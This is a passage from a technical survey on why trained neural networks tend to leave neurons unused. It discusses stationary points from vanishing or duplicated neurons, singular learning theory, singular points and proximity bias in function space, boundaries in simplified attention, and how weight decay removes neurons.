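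Much the same happens to a vanishing neuron in a larger network. If the neuron has a single outgoing weight v, giving it small incoming weights w, a small bias b and a much smaller v changes the loss by about v times the sum of e·σ(w·x + b) over the examples. If that sum isn't zero, the right sign of v lowers the loss. A network with a vanishing neuron can therefore be at a minimum only if no such small change lowers the loss, which roughly means that adding another neuron wouldn't help.

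A ReLU neuron is dead if its pre-activation is negative on all the training data. If it is clearly negative, small changes to the neuron's weights leave it off, whatever the sign of v. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) proves that a minimum of a smaller ReLU network remains a minimum when we add neurons of this kind. Small changes to only the added neurons' weights don't change the loss. These dead neurons are therefore trapped, whereas a neuron with all its weights at zero is usually at a saddle point.

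### Splitting one neuron into two

Duplicate neurons are less predictable. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) studies networks with one hidden layer, one output and tanh activation. It starts from the best network with one neuron fewer and splits one neuron, with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v, into two. Both copies keep u, and their outgoing weights are αv and (1 − α)v. The larger network computes the same function for any α, including negative values, so the smaller network's stationary point becomes a line of stationary points.

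What matters next is how the loss changes when the copies move apart. Suppose the first copy's incoming weights change by (1 − α)d and the second's by −αd, where d is any small vector. The weighted average of the two stays at u, so the first-order effects cancel. The second-order change in the loss is

½ · α(1 − α) · dᵀAd, with A = v · Σ ℓ′ · σ″(u·x) · xxᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples, ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the network's output, and x includes a constant 1 for the bias. If dᵀAd is positive for every d, moving apart raises the loss when α is between 0 and 1 and lowers it when α is outside that range. Fukumizu and Amari prove that the settings with α strictly between 0 and 1 are then local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles, provided the loss curves upwards in every direction at the smaller network's minimum. If dᵀAd is always negative,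 the two ranges change places. If it is positive for some d and negative for others, every point on the line is a saddle.

They checked this on a network with one input, two neurons and no biases, using the logistic function for σ. The target was 2σ(x) − σ(4x) plus a little noise, which two neurons can fit almost perfectly. The best single neuron had an incoming weight of 0.475 and an outgoing weight of 0.984, and A, here a single number, was 1.91. They split this neuron into two equal copies and tried a million random nearby settings of the weights, all of which had a higher loss. A network can therefore get stuck with two copies of one neuron even though two different neurons would fit the target better.

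Training may still escape such a local minimum, though. Fukumizu and Amari tested a network with two inputs and three neurons. A often had mixed signs, but for some data sets it didn't, which produced local minima. They started training close to one of these and updated the weights after each example. The error barely fell for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly. In their explanation, randomness in the updates moves the weights along the line of equal loss during the plateau, until the weights reach a stretch of saddles and escape.

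Fukumizu and Amari found only saddles for vanishing neurons, as in the one-neuron example. They could not determine whether the local minima made of duplicate neurons also exist in networks with more than one output.

### How common are these points?

Şimşek and colleagues counted the families of solutions and stationary points that smaller networks produce in a wider one. Suppose a task needs exactly r* neurons in one hidden layer, and the solution is unique except for the order of the neurons. In a wider network with m neurons, the solutions form flat families in which the extra neurons duplicate necessary ones or cancel each other out. A stationary point of a network with too few neurons, r < r*, also becomes families of stationary points in the wider network, one for each way of assigning the m neurons to the r roles so that no role is empty. For example, two roles and three neurons give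 six families.

If a task needs 30 neurons and the network has 31, their formulas imply that each stationary point of the 29-neuron network (not counting reorderings of its neurons) produces about 6.6 times as many families as all the solutions together. If the network has 300 neurons, the families of solutions outnumber the stationary families from all narrower networks combined by more than 26,000 to one, under an assumption about how many distinct stationary points the narrower networks have.

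These figures count families without measuring how often training reaches them, but a small experiment supports the same conclusion. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks of different widths to imitate one with four neurons, using 50 random starts for each width. Networks with five neurons reached a perfect fit from only some of the starts, while networks with 45 neurons always did. This suggests that extra width helps training avoid the functions computed by networks too small for the task.

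A further experiment used 50 networks, each with ten hidden neurons and a specially chosen activation function, to fit a target that needed four neurons. All 50 fitted it almost perfectly. Each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a neuron in the target network or part of a group that contributed nothing to the output, so every network had an effective width of four. Among the neurons that contributed nothing, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero, and 54 belonged to pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights.

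Şimşek and colleagues prove that, for activation functions of this kind and data that cover the whole input space, every perfect solution has this form. Training could not have found a perfect solution of any other form, so its outcome is not strong evidence of sparsity bias, which can be detected only where equally good solutions use more neurons.

### The embedding principle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, extended neuron splitting to fully connected networks of any depth. Their embedding principle holds that the loss landscape of a network contains every stationary point of every narrower network of the same depth. Repeated splitting maps each of these points into the wider network without changing the function. A longer follow-up, *Embedding Principle* (2021), proves that this method works for any training data,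 loss function and activation function.

Each split generally adds at least one direction in which the loss is flat, and it can also add directions in which the loss falls. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two neurons on a small curve-fitting task until it reached a minimum, then split one neuron into equal parts. With three neurons there was one direction of falling loss, and with four there were two. On the Iris data, a set of flower measurements, the number rose from three to five to seven. Splitting can therefore turn a minimum into a saddle, but Şimşek and colleagues prove that a saddle with a direction of negative curvature remains a saddle after splitting.

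Training seems to pass close to such points. Zhang and colleagues trained a network of 500 tanh neurons on 50 data points, starting from small weights. The loss stalled while the network's output was very close to that of the best one-neuron network, and by the end of training the output was close to that of a three-neuron network.

In a larger test, they trained a network with 400 ReLU neurons on 1,000 MNIST digits and stopped at a plateau. They discarded neurons with very small weights and grouped the rest by the direction of their incoming weights, which left 58 groups. They then merged each group into one neuron and trained the reduced network further. It soon stalled at the same loss, where it gave the same answer as the original on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images.

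This shows that a wide network can temporarily compute almost the same function as a much narrower one, but not that training settles there, since the MNIST reduction took place at a plateau. The small starting weights may also be essential, because they place the network near the point where all weights are zero and no neuron contributes to the output.

### Targets that make a small network stationary

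A stationary point would matter little if it occurred only for a few exceptional data sets. With squared error and enough data, training amounts to minimizing a distance between the network's function and a target in a larger space of functions. Shahverdi and colleagues call a set of weight settings critically exposed if the targets for which it contains a stationary point fill some region of that larger space, however small. A target drawn at random from the whole space then has a positive chance of being one of these targets.

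Their Theorem 4.3 concerns fully connected networks without biases, whose activation function σ is a polynomial with σ(0) = 0. Let S be the set of parameter settings at which all the incoming and outgoing weights of certain chosen hidden neurons are zero, which switches those neurons off, with at least one neuron left on in every hidden layer. The theorem states that S and every open part of it are critically exposed.

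The proof works by counting dimensions. A setting of the weights is stationary when the line from the network's function to the target is perpendicular to every direction in which small changes to the weights can move the function. Suppose the smaller network's functions form a surface of dimension d in a space of dimension N. At a typical point on the surface, the perpendicular directions form a space of dimension N − d. Moving the point over the surface adds d dimensions, so the targets for which some setting of the smaller network is stationary fill a region of dimension N. Similarly, the lines perpendicular to a curve on paper sweep out an area.

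The smaller network's count of perpendicular directions also holds for the larger network, because the weights of a vanished neuron have zero gradient and so add no directions in which the function can move. Extra weights usually do add such directions, which leaves fewer perpendicular ones.

By contrast, Shahverdi and colleagues prove that in convolutional networks with a single filter per layer and suitable polynomial activations, no lower-dimensional algebraic set of weights is critically exposed unless it includes weights that make the network output zero for every input. Shrinking such a network means setting the entries at one end of a filter to zero. The other entries still carry a signal, so the zero entries generally keep a gradient. The result doesn't cover the usual designs with many filters per layer.

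Shahverdi and colleagues present Theorem 4.3 as support for a geometric explanation of sparsity bias, but a setting can be stationary without being attractive. In the one-neuron example, the origin is stationary for every target slope, which is the strongest form of critical exposure. However, it is a saddle for every nonzero slope, and training started almost anywhere nearby moves away. Shahverdi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish minima from saddles, and appeal to Chen and colleagues' finding that gradient noise can make saddles attractive.

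Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026) conclude in *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* that in networks with one hidden layer, stationary points with inactive neurons must be saddles unless the loss there is zero. The result requires that small changes to the weights can reach every nearby function the network can compute. Where this condition holds, these saddles can slow training, but they cannot trap it without noise or some other force.

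### The argument from volume

Another argument for small networks is based on how much of parameter space they occupy. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the function. Ten such neurons with 100 inputs each leave 1,000 weights free. By contrast, Shahverdi and colleagues prove that, for most polynomial activation functions of high enough degree, almost every function the full network can compute comes from only finitely many weight settings. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes much of the freedom in oversized networks to weight changes that leave the function unchanged.

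If both weights in the one-neuron example are random numbers between −1 and 1, the chance that their product is within 0.01 of zero is about 5.6%, while the chance that it is within 0.01 of 0.5 is about 0.7%. The network is therefore about eight times as likely to be this close to the zero function, which needs no neuron, as to a slope of 0.5.

This argument favours different settings from the one about vanishing neurons, whose incoming weights must be zero too. The extra volume comes from incoming weights that can take any value, so a network drawn at random from all the settings that compute a small function would typically have switched-off neurons with ordinary incoming weights. Volume alone therefore can't explain why a neuron's incoming weights would shrink to zero.

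### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes the volume argument precise for Bayesian learning. A weight setting is "singular" in this sense if some change to the weights has no first-order effect on the function; the term does not refer to singular points of function space. In *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, Amari, Park and Ozeki trace such settings to the symmetry and degeneration of hidden neurons. They also point out that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to each parameter, degenerates at these settings. The usual statistical methods for choosing a model's size rely on this matrix, so they fail there.

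The theory measures volume by a number called the learning coefficient, λ. Near a chosen parameter setting, some settings have an average loss within ε of the lowest value in that neighbourhood. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings falls in proportion to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly. For a model whose d parameters all affect the function independently, λ is d/2.

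A neuron with two inputs and no activation function, f(x) = v·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), shows the difference when the loss is squared error. If the target has a nonzero slope, both of the function's slopes must be within about √ε of the target's. The volume is then proportional to √ε·√ε = ε, so λ = 1. If the target is the zero function, it is enough for v to be within about √ε of zero, so the volume is proportional to √ε and λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller divides the first volume by 100 but the second by only 10.

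Bayesian learning doesn't pick a single setting. It starts with a prior, a spread of probability over all settings, and multiplies the probability of each by exp(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. The result is the posterior. The free energy F of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the region's total after this multiplication, so regions with lower free energy end up with more probability. For large n,

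F ≈ n·L₀ + λ·log n

where L₀ is the lowest average loss in the region and smaller terms are left out. The second term arises because only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss count for much, and these take up a volume of about n^(−λ).

The formula describes a trade-off between fit and volume. In the two-input example, the zero function has an advantage of ½·log n from its lower λ and a disadvantage of n times its extra loss per example. If we ignore the smaller terms, the posterior favours the zero function as long as that extra loss is below about 0.023 for 100 examples, or about 0.0005 for 10,000. As the data grow, a better fit therefore outweighs the preference for a smaller network. The smaller network's advantage keeps growing with n only if it fits equally well.

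This applies to a trained network only if SGD ends up in each region about as often as the posterior would. There is no general reason to expect that, because SGD follows one path from one starting point for a limited time and may never come near the region with the lowest free energy.

In the one-neuron example with a target slope of 2, gradient flow from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5 ends at about 1.55 and 1.29, because it keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, whereas the posterior would spread over the whole curve w₁w₂ = 2. Gradient noise adds some randomness, but not necessarily the kind that would produce the posterior. In Dufort-Labbé and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the kind of noise strongly affected how many neurons died. The architecture, data and volume of each region were the same throughout, so volume alone cannot explain the difference.

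## Singular points of function space and whether training settles there

A network with surplus neurons can compute the same function at many different weight settings, but function space, the set of all functions an architecture can compute, contains each function only once. In many networks, the functions that need fewer neurons lie at singular points of this space, where it isn't smooth, such as tips, creases and crossings. Shahverdi and colleagues base their explanation of sparsity bias partly on this geometry. Ribot and colleagues later found that the geometry almost never makes a smaller network the best approximation near a target.

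### A function space made of matrices

Suppose a network has one hidden layer, one output, no biases and the activation function σ(z) = z². A neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v contributes v(w·x)², which equals xᵀ(v·wwᵀ)x. The matrix wwᵀ has rank one, so a network with k neurons computes

f(x) = xᵀAx, with A = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + v_k w_k w_kᵀ

and A has rank at most k. Every symmetric matrix of rank at most k has this form, so the function space is the set of these matrices.

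With two inputs and one neuron, the function is p·x₁² + 2q·x₁x₂ + r·x₂², and A has rank at most one exactly when pr = q². This equation describes two cones joined at their tips. The surface is smooth except at the shared tip, which is the zero function and the only one that needs no neuron.

With three inputs and two neurons, A has six different entries. Its rank is at most two, so its determinant is zero and the function space is a five-dimensional surface in a six-dimensional space. At a typical matrix of rank two, this surface extends in five independent directions. At a matrix of rank one, it extends in six, because adding a small multiple of uuᵀ keeps the rank at most two for any vector u, and the matrices uuᵀ span all six dimensions. A point is singular if its tangent space has more dimensions than the function space. The singular points here are the matrices of rank one or zero, which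 represent exactly the functions a network with one neuron could compute.

### Singular points in deeper networks

Theorem 4.2 of Shahverdi and colleagues extends some of this to fully connected networks of any depth without biases. It shows that a network's function is a singular point if the outgoing weights of its switched-off neurons are zero and three other conditions hold. The activation function must be a polynomial with more nonzero coefficients than the function space has dimensions. Every hidden layer must keep at least one active neuron. The third condition resembles a bottleneck. At least one hidden layer with switched-off neurons must take its input from a layer that has no more active neurons than any layer before it, counting the inputs as a layer.

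The width condition always holds if the first hidden layer has a switched-off neuron, because no layer comes before the inputs. It can fail if only the second hidden layer has one. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to such a network if it has two inputs and five active neurons in the first hidden layer.

The proof uses the freedom of a switched-off neuron. While its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights w can take any value without changing the function. For each value of w, a small outgoing weight would move the function in the direction

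λ(x) · σ(w·h(x))

where h(x) is the list of outputs from the layer below and λ(x) accounts for the layers above. Different values of w give different directions. If σ has enough terms, there are more independent directions than the function space has dimensions, which can't happen at a smooth point. The width condition ensures that h(x) can vary in every direction. With two inputs and five active neurons, h(x) traces out only a two-dimensional surface in five-dimensional space, so different polynomials in h might be the same function of x.

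The condition on the activation function is strict. For most polynomials of high enough degree, the function space has as many dimensions as the network has weights. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights, so the polynomial would need more than 79,400 terms. Singular points also occur under weaker conditions. Shahverdi and colleagues studied a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and the activation x³ + x², which has only two terms. The network's function space has six dimensions, and they found that its singular points form a three-dimensional set. These points are the functions the network computes when one hidden neuron's outgoing weight is zero or when both hidden neurons have the same incoming weights.

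The paper leaves open whether every singular point of a deep polynomial network comes from a smaller network. ReLU and GELU aren't polynomials, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The paper sketches an extension to smooth activation functions, based on polynomial approximation, but leaves the proof to later work.

### Crossings in convolutional networks

Singular points can be of different kinds. In the plane, the curve (t² − 1, t(t² − 1)) passes through the origin at t = −1 and t = 1, crossing itself there, and its speed is never zero. The curve (t², t³) has a sharp point, called a cusp, at the origin, where its speed falls to zero.

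Shahverdi and colleagues compare fully connected networks with convolutional networks that have a single filter per layer and no biases. They prove that, for most high-degree polynomial activation functions σ with σ(0) = 0, the singular points of the convolutional networks, apart from the zero function, are all points where the function space crosses itself. They group the singular points of fully connected networks with the cusp, because some weight changes lose their first-order effect on the function at the corresponding weight settings.

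A small example from Ribot and colleagues shows how a crossing arises. The network has three inputs, the activation z², a first filter (a, b) and a second filter (c, e):

f(x) = c(ax₁ + bx₂)² + e(ax₂ + bx₃)²

If a and e are zero, only the term cb²x₂² remains. Moving b to the first place in its filter and c to the second place in its own gives the same function. Two separate parts of parameter space therefore give this function, and two smooth sheets of function space cross there. If only a is zero, the function is cb²x₂² + eb²x₃². No compensating shift of the filter entries is then possible, and the function isn't a singular point.

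A "subnetwork" in this comparison has shorter filters, not fewer filters, so the comparison is not direct evidence about whether a convolutional network discards whole filters, as ResNet-18 did in the experiments of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues.

Shahverdi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that convolutional networks can learn well even if almost all their weights start at zero. This fits their result about filter entries, but it doesn't show that trained convolutional networks use all their filters.

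### Testing the geometric explanation

One explanation of sparsity bias has four steps. Functions that a smaller network could compute are singular points of function space. The weight settings that produce these functions are stationary for a non-negligible set of targets. Noise draws training towards stationary points, so training is biased towards smaller networks.

The argument doesn't need singular points. In the single-filter convolutional networks, smaller functions can be singular even though their weight settings are stationary only for a negligible set of targets. Conversely, the one-neuron example f(x) = w₂·w₁·x has a smooth function space, the line of all slopes, but the origin of its parameter space is stationary for every target. The proof that smaller networks are often stationary (Theorem 4.3) relies on the zero gradient of a vanished neuron and doesn't use singularity.

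Singularity is also a property of a function, but training changes weights, and different weights can give the same function. A neuron whose outgoing weights are zero contributes nothing to the function, whatever its incoming weights are. Training usually brings such a neuron back into use if its incoming weights are nonzero, but the neuron is stuck if they are zero too.

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) run into the same difficulty in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, which studies networks with the activation σ(z) = zʳ. They call a weight setting critical if small weight changes can move the function in fewer independent directions than usual. They prove that, for large enough r, the critical settings are exactly those with an inactive or redundant neuron. A neuron is inactive if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant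 if its incoming weights are a multiple of another neuron's.

The proof uses Mason's theorem, which restricts when high powers of polynomials can cancel each other. If no layer after the inputs has more than ten neurons, the exponent r must exceed 810 for one hidden layer and 72,900 for two.

Kohn and colleagues interpret their theorem as a mathematical view of the tendency towards simple functions. They point out that the gradient never has a component in a direction that leaves the function unchanged to first order, so training is more constrained near critical settings. But this constraint doesn't pull the weights towards those settings. For example, a neuron with zero outgoing weights and ordinary incoming weights is at a critical setting, and the next training step usually moves it away. Kohn and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover the dynamics of training.

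Smaller networks are often stationary. But this is true of every smaller size, so it doesn't explain why training would end at one size rather than another, or at any of them rather than at a stationary point where the larger network uses all its neurons.

Shahverdi and colleagues first describe stationary points as local attractors for noisy gradient descent, and later say more cautiously that these points can become attractors when there is noise. Whether they do depends on how strong the noise is compared with how strongly the loss pulls training away from the point.

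The paper leaves open whether smaller networks are local minima for a non-negligible set of targets. If they were, they would attract training even without noise.

### Tangent cones and proximity bias

Ribot and colleagues study a version of this question in function space. They represent the data by a target function h and ask which function in the network's function space is closest to it. A function f in that space is locally best for h if no nearby function in the space is closer to h. The local Voronoi cell of f is the set of all targets for which f is locally best.

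Proximity bias favours a smaller model if the local Voronoi cells of its functions together fill some region of the surrounding space, however small. For a non-negligible set of targets, the larger network would then arrive at a function that the smaller one could compute.

Whether this happens depends on the tangent cone at f, the set of directions in which one can leave f while staying, to first order, in function space. If the arrow from f to the target makes an acute angle with one of these directions, a small move in that direction brings f closer to the target, so f isn't locally best. At a locally best f, the arrow must therefore make a right or obtuse angle with every tangent direction. The arrows that satisfy this condition form the normal cone.

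The two plane curves give opposite results. At the cusp of (t², t³), the only tangent direction points to the right. For a target (−1, b), the squared distance from the curve is

(t² + 1)² + (t³ − b)² = 1 + b² + 2t² − 2bt³ + t⁴ + t⁶

Near t = 0, the term 2t² outweighs the later terms, so the cusp is locally best whatever b is. The same holds for every target to the left of the cusp. This is a strong proximity bias. At the self-crossing, the curve leaves the origin in four directions, forwards and backwards along slopes of 1 and −1. The direction to any other target makes an acute angle with at least one of these, so the crossing is locally best only if it is the target.

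Training can therefore favour special points only if few directions lead away from them. Ribot and colleagues show that proximity bias can't favour a lower-dimensional model at smooth points. Some singular points, like the cusp, have fewer directions leading away than a smooth point does, while others, like the crossing, have more.

### Why an extra neuron always helps

Theorem 3.4 of Ribot and colleagues applies to networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons. If a function can also be represented with one neuron fewer, it is locally best in the larger network's function space only if it equals the target. Otherwise, the larger network can represent nearby functions that fit the target better. The theorem holds for any nonconstant activation function, including ReLU and GELU, and for any number of outputs, provided that the output layer has no activation function.

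To prove this, let f be a function that the smaller network can compute. We can add to f a neuron with any incoming weights w, any bias b and a small outgoing weight t, which gives f + t·σ(w·x + b). Because t can be positive or negative, the tangent cone contains both the direction σ(w·x + b) and its opposite. If f is locally best, the arrow from f to the target makes an acute angle with neither direction, so it is perpendicular to both. This holds for every w and b, so the arrow is perpendicular to every function that a single neuron can compute. Linear combinations of these functions equal or come arbitrarily close to every function in the surrounding space, so the arrow has length zero and f is the target.

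A switched-off neuron's free incoming weights make many directions available. The proof of Theorem 4.2 uses these directions to show that f is singular, and the proof here uses them to show that f is easy to improve.

In the matrix example, suppose the target is the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1, and we measure error by the sum of squared differences between entries. The best matrix of rank one has diagonal 3, 0, 0 and an error of 4 + 1 = 5. A second neuron that adds 0.1 to the middle entry reduces the error to 1.9² + 1 = 4.61. The best matrix of rank two has diagonal 3, 2, 0 and an error of 1. In general, by the Eckart–Young theorem, the best approximation of rank at most k has rank exactly k unless the target has lower rank.

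In the one-neuron example, the zero function has a loss of ½s², where s is the target slope. If s is nonzero, any small slope with the same sign has a lower loss, so the zero function is a local minimum only if s = 0.

The argument still works on a finite training set if we replace each function with the list of its outputs on the training inputs. With squared error and ReLU, for instance, the smaller network is locally best only if it fits every training label exactly. Noisy labels make this unlikely unless the smaller network is large enough to memorize them.

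A neuron can still become almost useless. If the target has the diagonal 3, 0.1, 0, the second neuron reduces the error by only 0.01, and a counting rule with a threshold could classify it as unused. If the target needs fewer neurons than the network has, the exact solution is a function that a smaller network can represent. Şimşek and colleagues studied this case when they trained ten-neuron networks on a four-neuron target. The theorem also covers only the fit to the target. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, which can move the minima.

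### Local minima that exist only in parameter space

Theorem 3.4 is consistent with Fukumizu and Amari's proof that splitting a neuron into two copies can produce a local minimum of the loss. That minimum is local with respect to small changes in the weights, whereas Ribot and colleagues consider small changes to the function, which may require large changes to the weights.

Suppose the best single neuron is v·σ(u·x), and the larger network contains two copies of it, each with outgoing weight v/2. By Theorem 3.4, unless the fit is already perfect, adding a small multiple of some other neuron σ(w·x) would reduce the loss. To add it, the network could first shift all the outgoing weight to one copy, which leaves the function unchanged. The other copy's outgoing weight is then zero, so its incoming weights could move from u to w without changing the function either. Giving that copy a small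 outgoing weight of the right sign would then reduce the loss.

The loss never rises along this path, but w may be far from u, and the gradient gives no guidance during the first two steps. Small changes around the two equal copies don't lower the loss. The map from weights to functions isn't locally open at this point, so small changes to the weights can't reach every nearby function in the function space. Ribot and colleagues rule out a local minimum with an inactive neuron and nonzero loss only where the map is locally open. The one-neuron example satisfies this condition at the origin, because small weights can produce every small slope, positive or negative.

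Fukumizu and Amari's experiment with three neurons, with its long plateau and sudden escape, fits this account.

A dead ReLU neuron is more firmly stuck. It too could reduce the loss if its incoming weights moved far enough, but they get no gradient from any batch, so even minibatch noise doesn't move them. Training can therefore settle at a function that a smaller network could compute, even though functions with lower loss lie arbitrarily close to it in function space.

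### Neurons missing from deep networks

In a deep network, later layers transform a neuron's output and can suppress some of the directions it would otherwise contribute, so the proof for one hidden layer doesn't carry over directly. Ribot and colleagues prove the result in several separate cases and conjecture it for one remaining kind of network.

| Neurons missing | Conditions | Result of Ribot and colleagues |
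| --- | --- | --- |
| One, with a single hidden layer | Any nonconstant activation | Smaller network locally best only if it computes the target |
| One from every hidden layer | Continuous activations | Smaller network locally best only if it computes the target |
| One from any hidden layer | Analytic activations, not a polynomial in that layer | No proximity bias |
| One from any hidden layer | Polynomial activations, with a high enough degree in that layer | No proximity bias |
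| Any number | Polynomials of any degree; smaller function space has fewer dimensions | Conjectured: no proximity bias |

If every hidden layer is missing one neuron (Theorem 3.10), the missing neurons can form a chain alongside the smaller network. The chain takes the inputs, passes its signal up through the layers without affecting the other neurons, and adds its result to the output. Its last weight can be small and of either sign, so the argument for one hidden layer applies again.

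If a neuron is missing from just one layer, adding it can affect the network's output only through the existing later layers. Theorem 3.15 covers this case when the activation functions are analytic (locally equal to a power series) and the one in the affected layer isn't a polynomial. Tanh and GELU meet both conditions, but ReLU isn't analytic because it has a kink at zero.

If the network has one output and the missing neuron is in the first hidden layer, the theorem is as strong as before, and the smaller network is locally best only if it computes the target. In the other cases, the smaller network may also be locally best for some targets it doesn't compute. The proof shows that every such target must satisfy more independent constraints than the smaller network has parameters, so these targets can't fill any region. The theorem also assumes continuously distributed inputs, so it applies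 to ideal data rather than a finite training set.

For polynomial activations, the proof works if the degree in the affected layer is at least the dimension of the smaller function space. Theorem 4.2 of Shahverdi and colleagues also requires at least this degree, though it concerns networks without biases. A polynomial with enough terms to make smaller networks singular therefore also provides enough directions to leave them.

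Low-degree polynomials allow rather trivial exceptions. Ribot and colleagues describe a network with two inputs, hidden layers of three neurons and one neuron, one output, the activation z³ and no biases. Its first hidden layer computes sums of three cubes, and every homogeneous cubic in two variables is such a sum. Many of these cubics are also sums of two cubes, so removing one of the three neurons shrinks the function space but leaves its dimension at four.

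If a target is close to a typical function of the smaller network, its best approximations are also functions of the smaller network, so there is proximity bias by definition. But the smaller network's functions already make up a substantial part of the larger network's function space. The larger network can also compute them with all three neurons active, so reaching one of them doesn't mean a neuron has gone unused.

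Conjecture 3.16 is that no other exceptions exist for polynomial activations, so there is no proximity bias whenever removing neurons lowers the dimension of the function space. Ribot and colleagues checked 10,768 small networks with two or three hidden layers of at most three neurons each and activations of degree two or three. Removing neurons lowered the dimension in 7,698 cases, and in all of these a sufficient condition for no proximity bias held at randomly chosen weights. They also tested 40,000 special sets of weights, such as those with further zeros or duplicate neurons, and found no counterexample. The networks were tiny, and these computations could have missed rarer exceptions.

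They also rule out proximity bias towards shorter filters in the single-filter convolutional networks that Shahverdi and colleagues studied. They conclude that a preference for smaller networks must usually come from something other than the geometry of function space, such as the training process or the structure of the target.

### Boundaries in attention

The clearest exceptions occur in attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. Ribot and colleagues study a simplified form called lightning self-attention, which leaves out the softmax, a step that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one. If the columns of X are the tokens, each described by d numbers, the output is

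f(X) = V·X·Xᵀ·A·X

where V and A are matrices of weights and A has rank at most a. The number a limits the size of the attention layer, much as width limits a layer of neurons. With more than one token and a between 2 and d, there is no proximity bias towards a lower rank of A.

The exception with several tokens has a = 1 and a single output per token. In that case V is a row vᵀ and A is a product kqᵀ, and the function becomes

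f(X) = (x₁ᵀSx₁ + x₂ᵀSx₂ + …) · qᵀX, with S = ½(vkᵀ + kvᵀ)

A matrix S of this form has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. If the target function has the same form but its S has two positive eigenvalues, the network can't reproduce it. Its best approximation may keep the larger eigenvalue and reduce the other to zero. The favoured functions lie on a boundary that the network can leave on only one side. Similarly, if only non-negative numbers are allowed, zero is the best approximation to every negative number.

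At this boundary, the vectors *v* and *k* point along the same line. No neuron disappears, and *A* still has rank one. With a single token, similar boundaries appear when *a* is at least 2 and 2*a* is less than *d*. The favoured functions there have *a* eigenvalues of one sign and *a* − 1 of the other. A matrix *A* of lower rank couldn't produce *a* eigenvalues of one sign, so these functions don't correspond to a smaller *a* either. These exceptions therefore show that boundaries can attract training without any neurons being discarded.

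Ribot and colleagues also tested whether training moves towards such a boundary. They used two tokens with two numbers each and a target that the network could not represent, whose S had eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2. The starting weights gave S eigenvalues of 1 and −0.05, and q started at its target value. They trained with Adam for 500 steps on 512 random inputs. They repeated this 30 times, each time training with both lightning attention and softmax attention on the same data. The ratio of the smaller to the larger singular value of S (here the absolute values of its eigenvalues) quickly fell to zero with lightning attention, as the theory predicts, and fell more slowly with softmax attention.

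The experiment was set up to make the effect visible, with a target beyond the boundary and a ratio of only 0.05 at the start. It included no comparison with a target the network could match, so the runs don't show how often ordinary tasks would push training to a boundary. No theorem covers the softmax version, and its labels came from a lightning-attention target, so the slower fall in its ratio could have a different cause.

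## How weight decay removes neurons

Ribot and colleagues' theorem that an extra neuron always improves an imperfect fit applies only to the loss on the data. Weight decay and L2 regularization add a penalty on the neuron's weights, so a neuron that improves the fit only slightly may increase the penalty more than it reduces the loss. Because the penalty applies to both the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, the best size for the neuron can be exactly zero.

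### A squared penalty on a product

In the one-neuron example, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, L2 regularization changes the loss to

½(w₁w₂ − s)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

where s is the target slope and λ is the strength of the penalty. The fit depends only on the product p = w₁w₂, so the first step is to find the cheapest way to produce a given p. Since (|w₁| − |w₂|)² is never negative, w₁² + w₂² is at least 2|w₁w₂|, and it equals this minimum when the two weights have the same size. The least penalty for a slope of p is therefore λ|p|.

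The remaining problem is to minimize ½(p − s)² + λ|p|. For positive s and p, the derivative is p − s + λ, so the best slope is s − λ if s is larger than λ. Otherwise, any positive slope increases the penalty λ|p| more than it reduces the error ½(p − s)², so the best slope is zero.

With s = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the best slope is 0.2. Each weight is then about 0.45, and the total is 0.025, compared with 0.045 at the origin. With λ = 0.4, the best slope is zero, so weight decay removes the neuron.

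For a network with a single weight, f(x) = w·x, and the penalty (λ/2)w², the best slope is s/(1 + λ), which is about 0.21 for λ = 0.4. No finite λ makes this slope zero, because w² is almost flat near zero. By contrast, the penalty λ|p| rises at rate λ as soon as p moves away from zero.

The penalty also changes the shape of the loss at the origin. Without it, the origin is a saddle with curvatures s and −s. The penalty adds λ to both. For s = 0.3, setting λ = 0.1 gives curvatures of 0.4 and −0.2, so the origin is still a saddle. Setting λ = 0.4 gives 0.7 and 0.1, so the origin becomes a minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, two equal small weights grow by 2% per step when λ = 0.1 and shrink by 1% per step when λ = 0.4. The shrinking weights become ten times smaller about every 230 steps but never reach exactly zero.

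Weight decay removes a neuron more easily if the neuron is useful on only a few examples. Suppose x is 1 on a share q of the training examples and 0 on the rest. The average loss on the data is q·½(w₁w₂ − s)², and the best slope is s − λ/q, or zero if λ is at least q·s. With s = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the neuron survives if x is 1 on every example but vanishes if x is 1 on only a quarter of them.

### From one neuron to a ReLU layer

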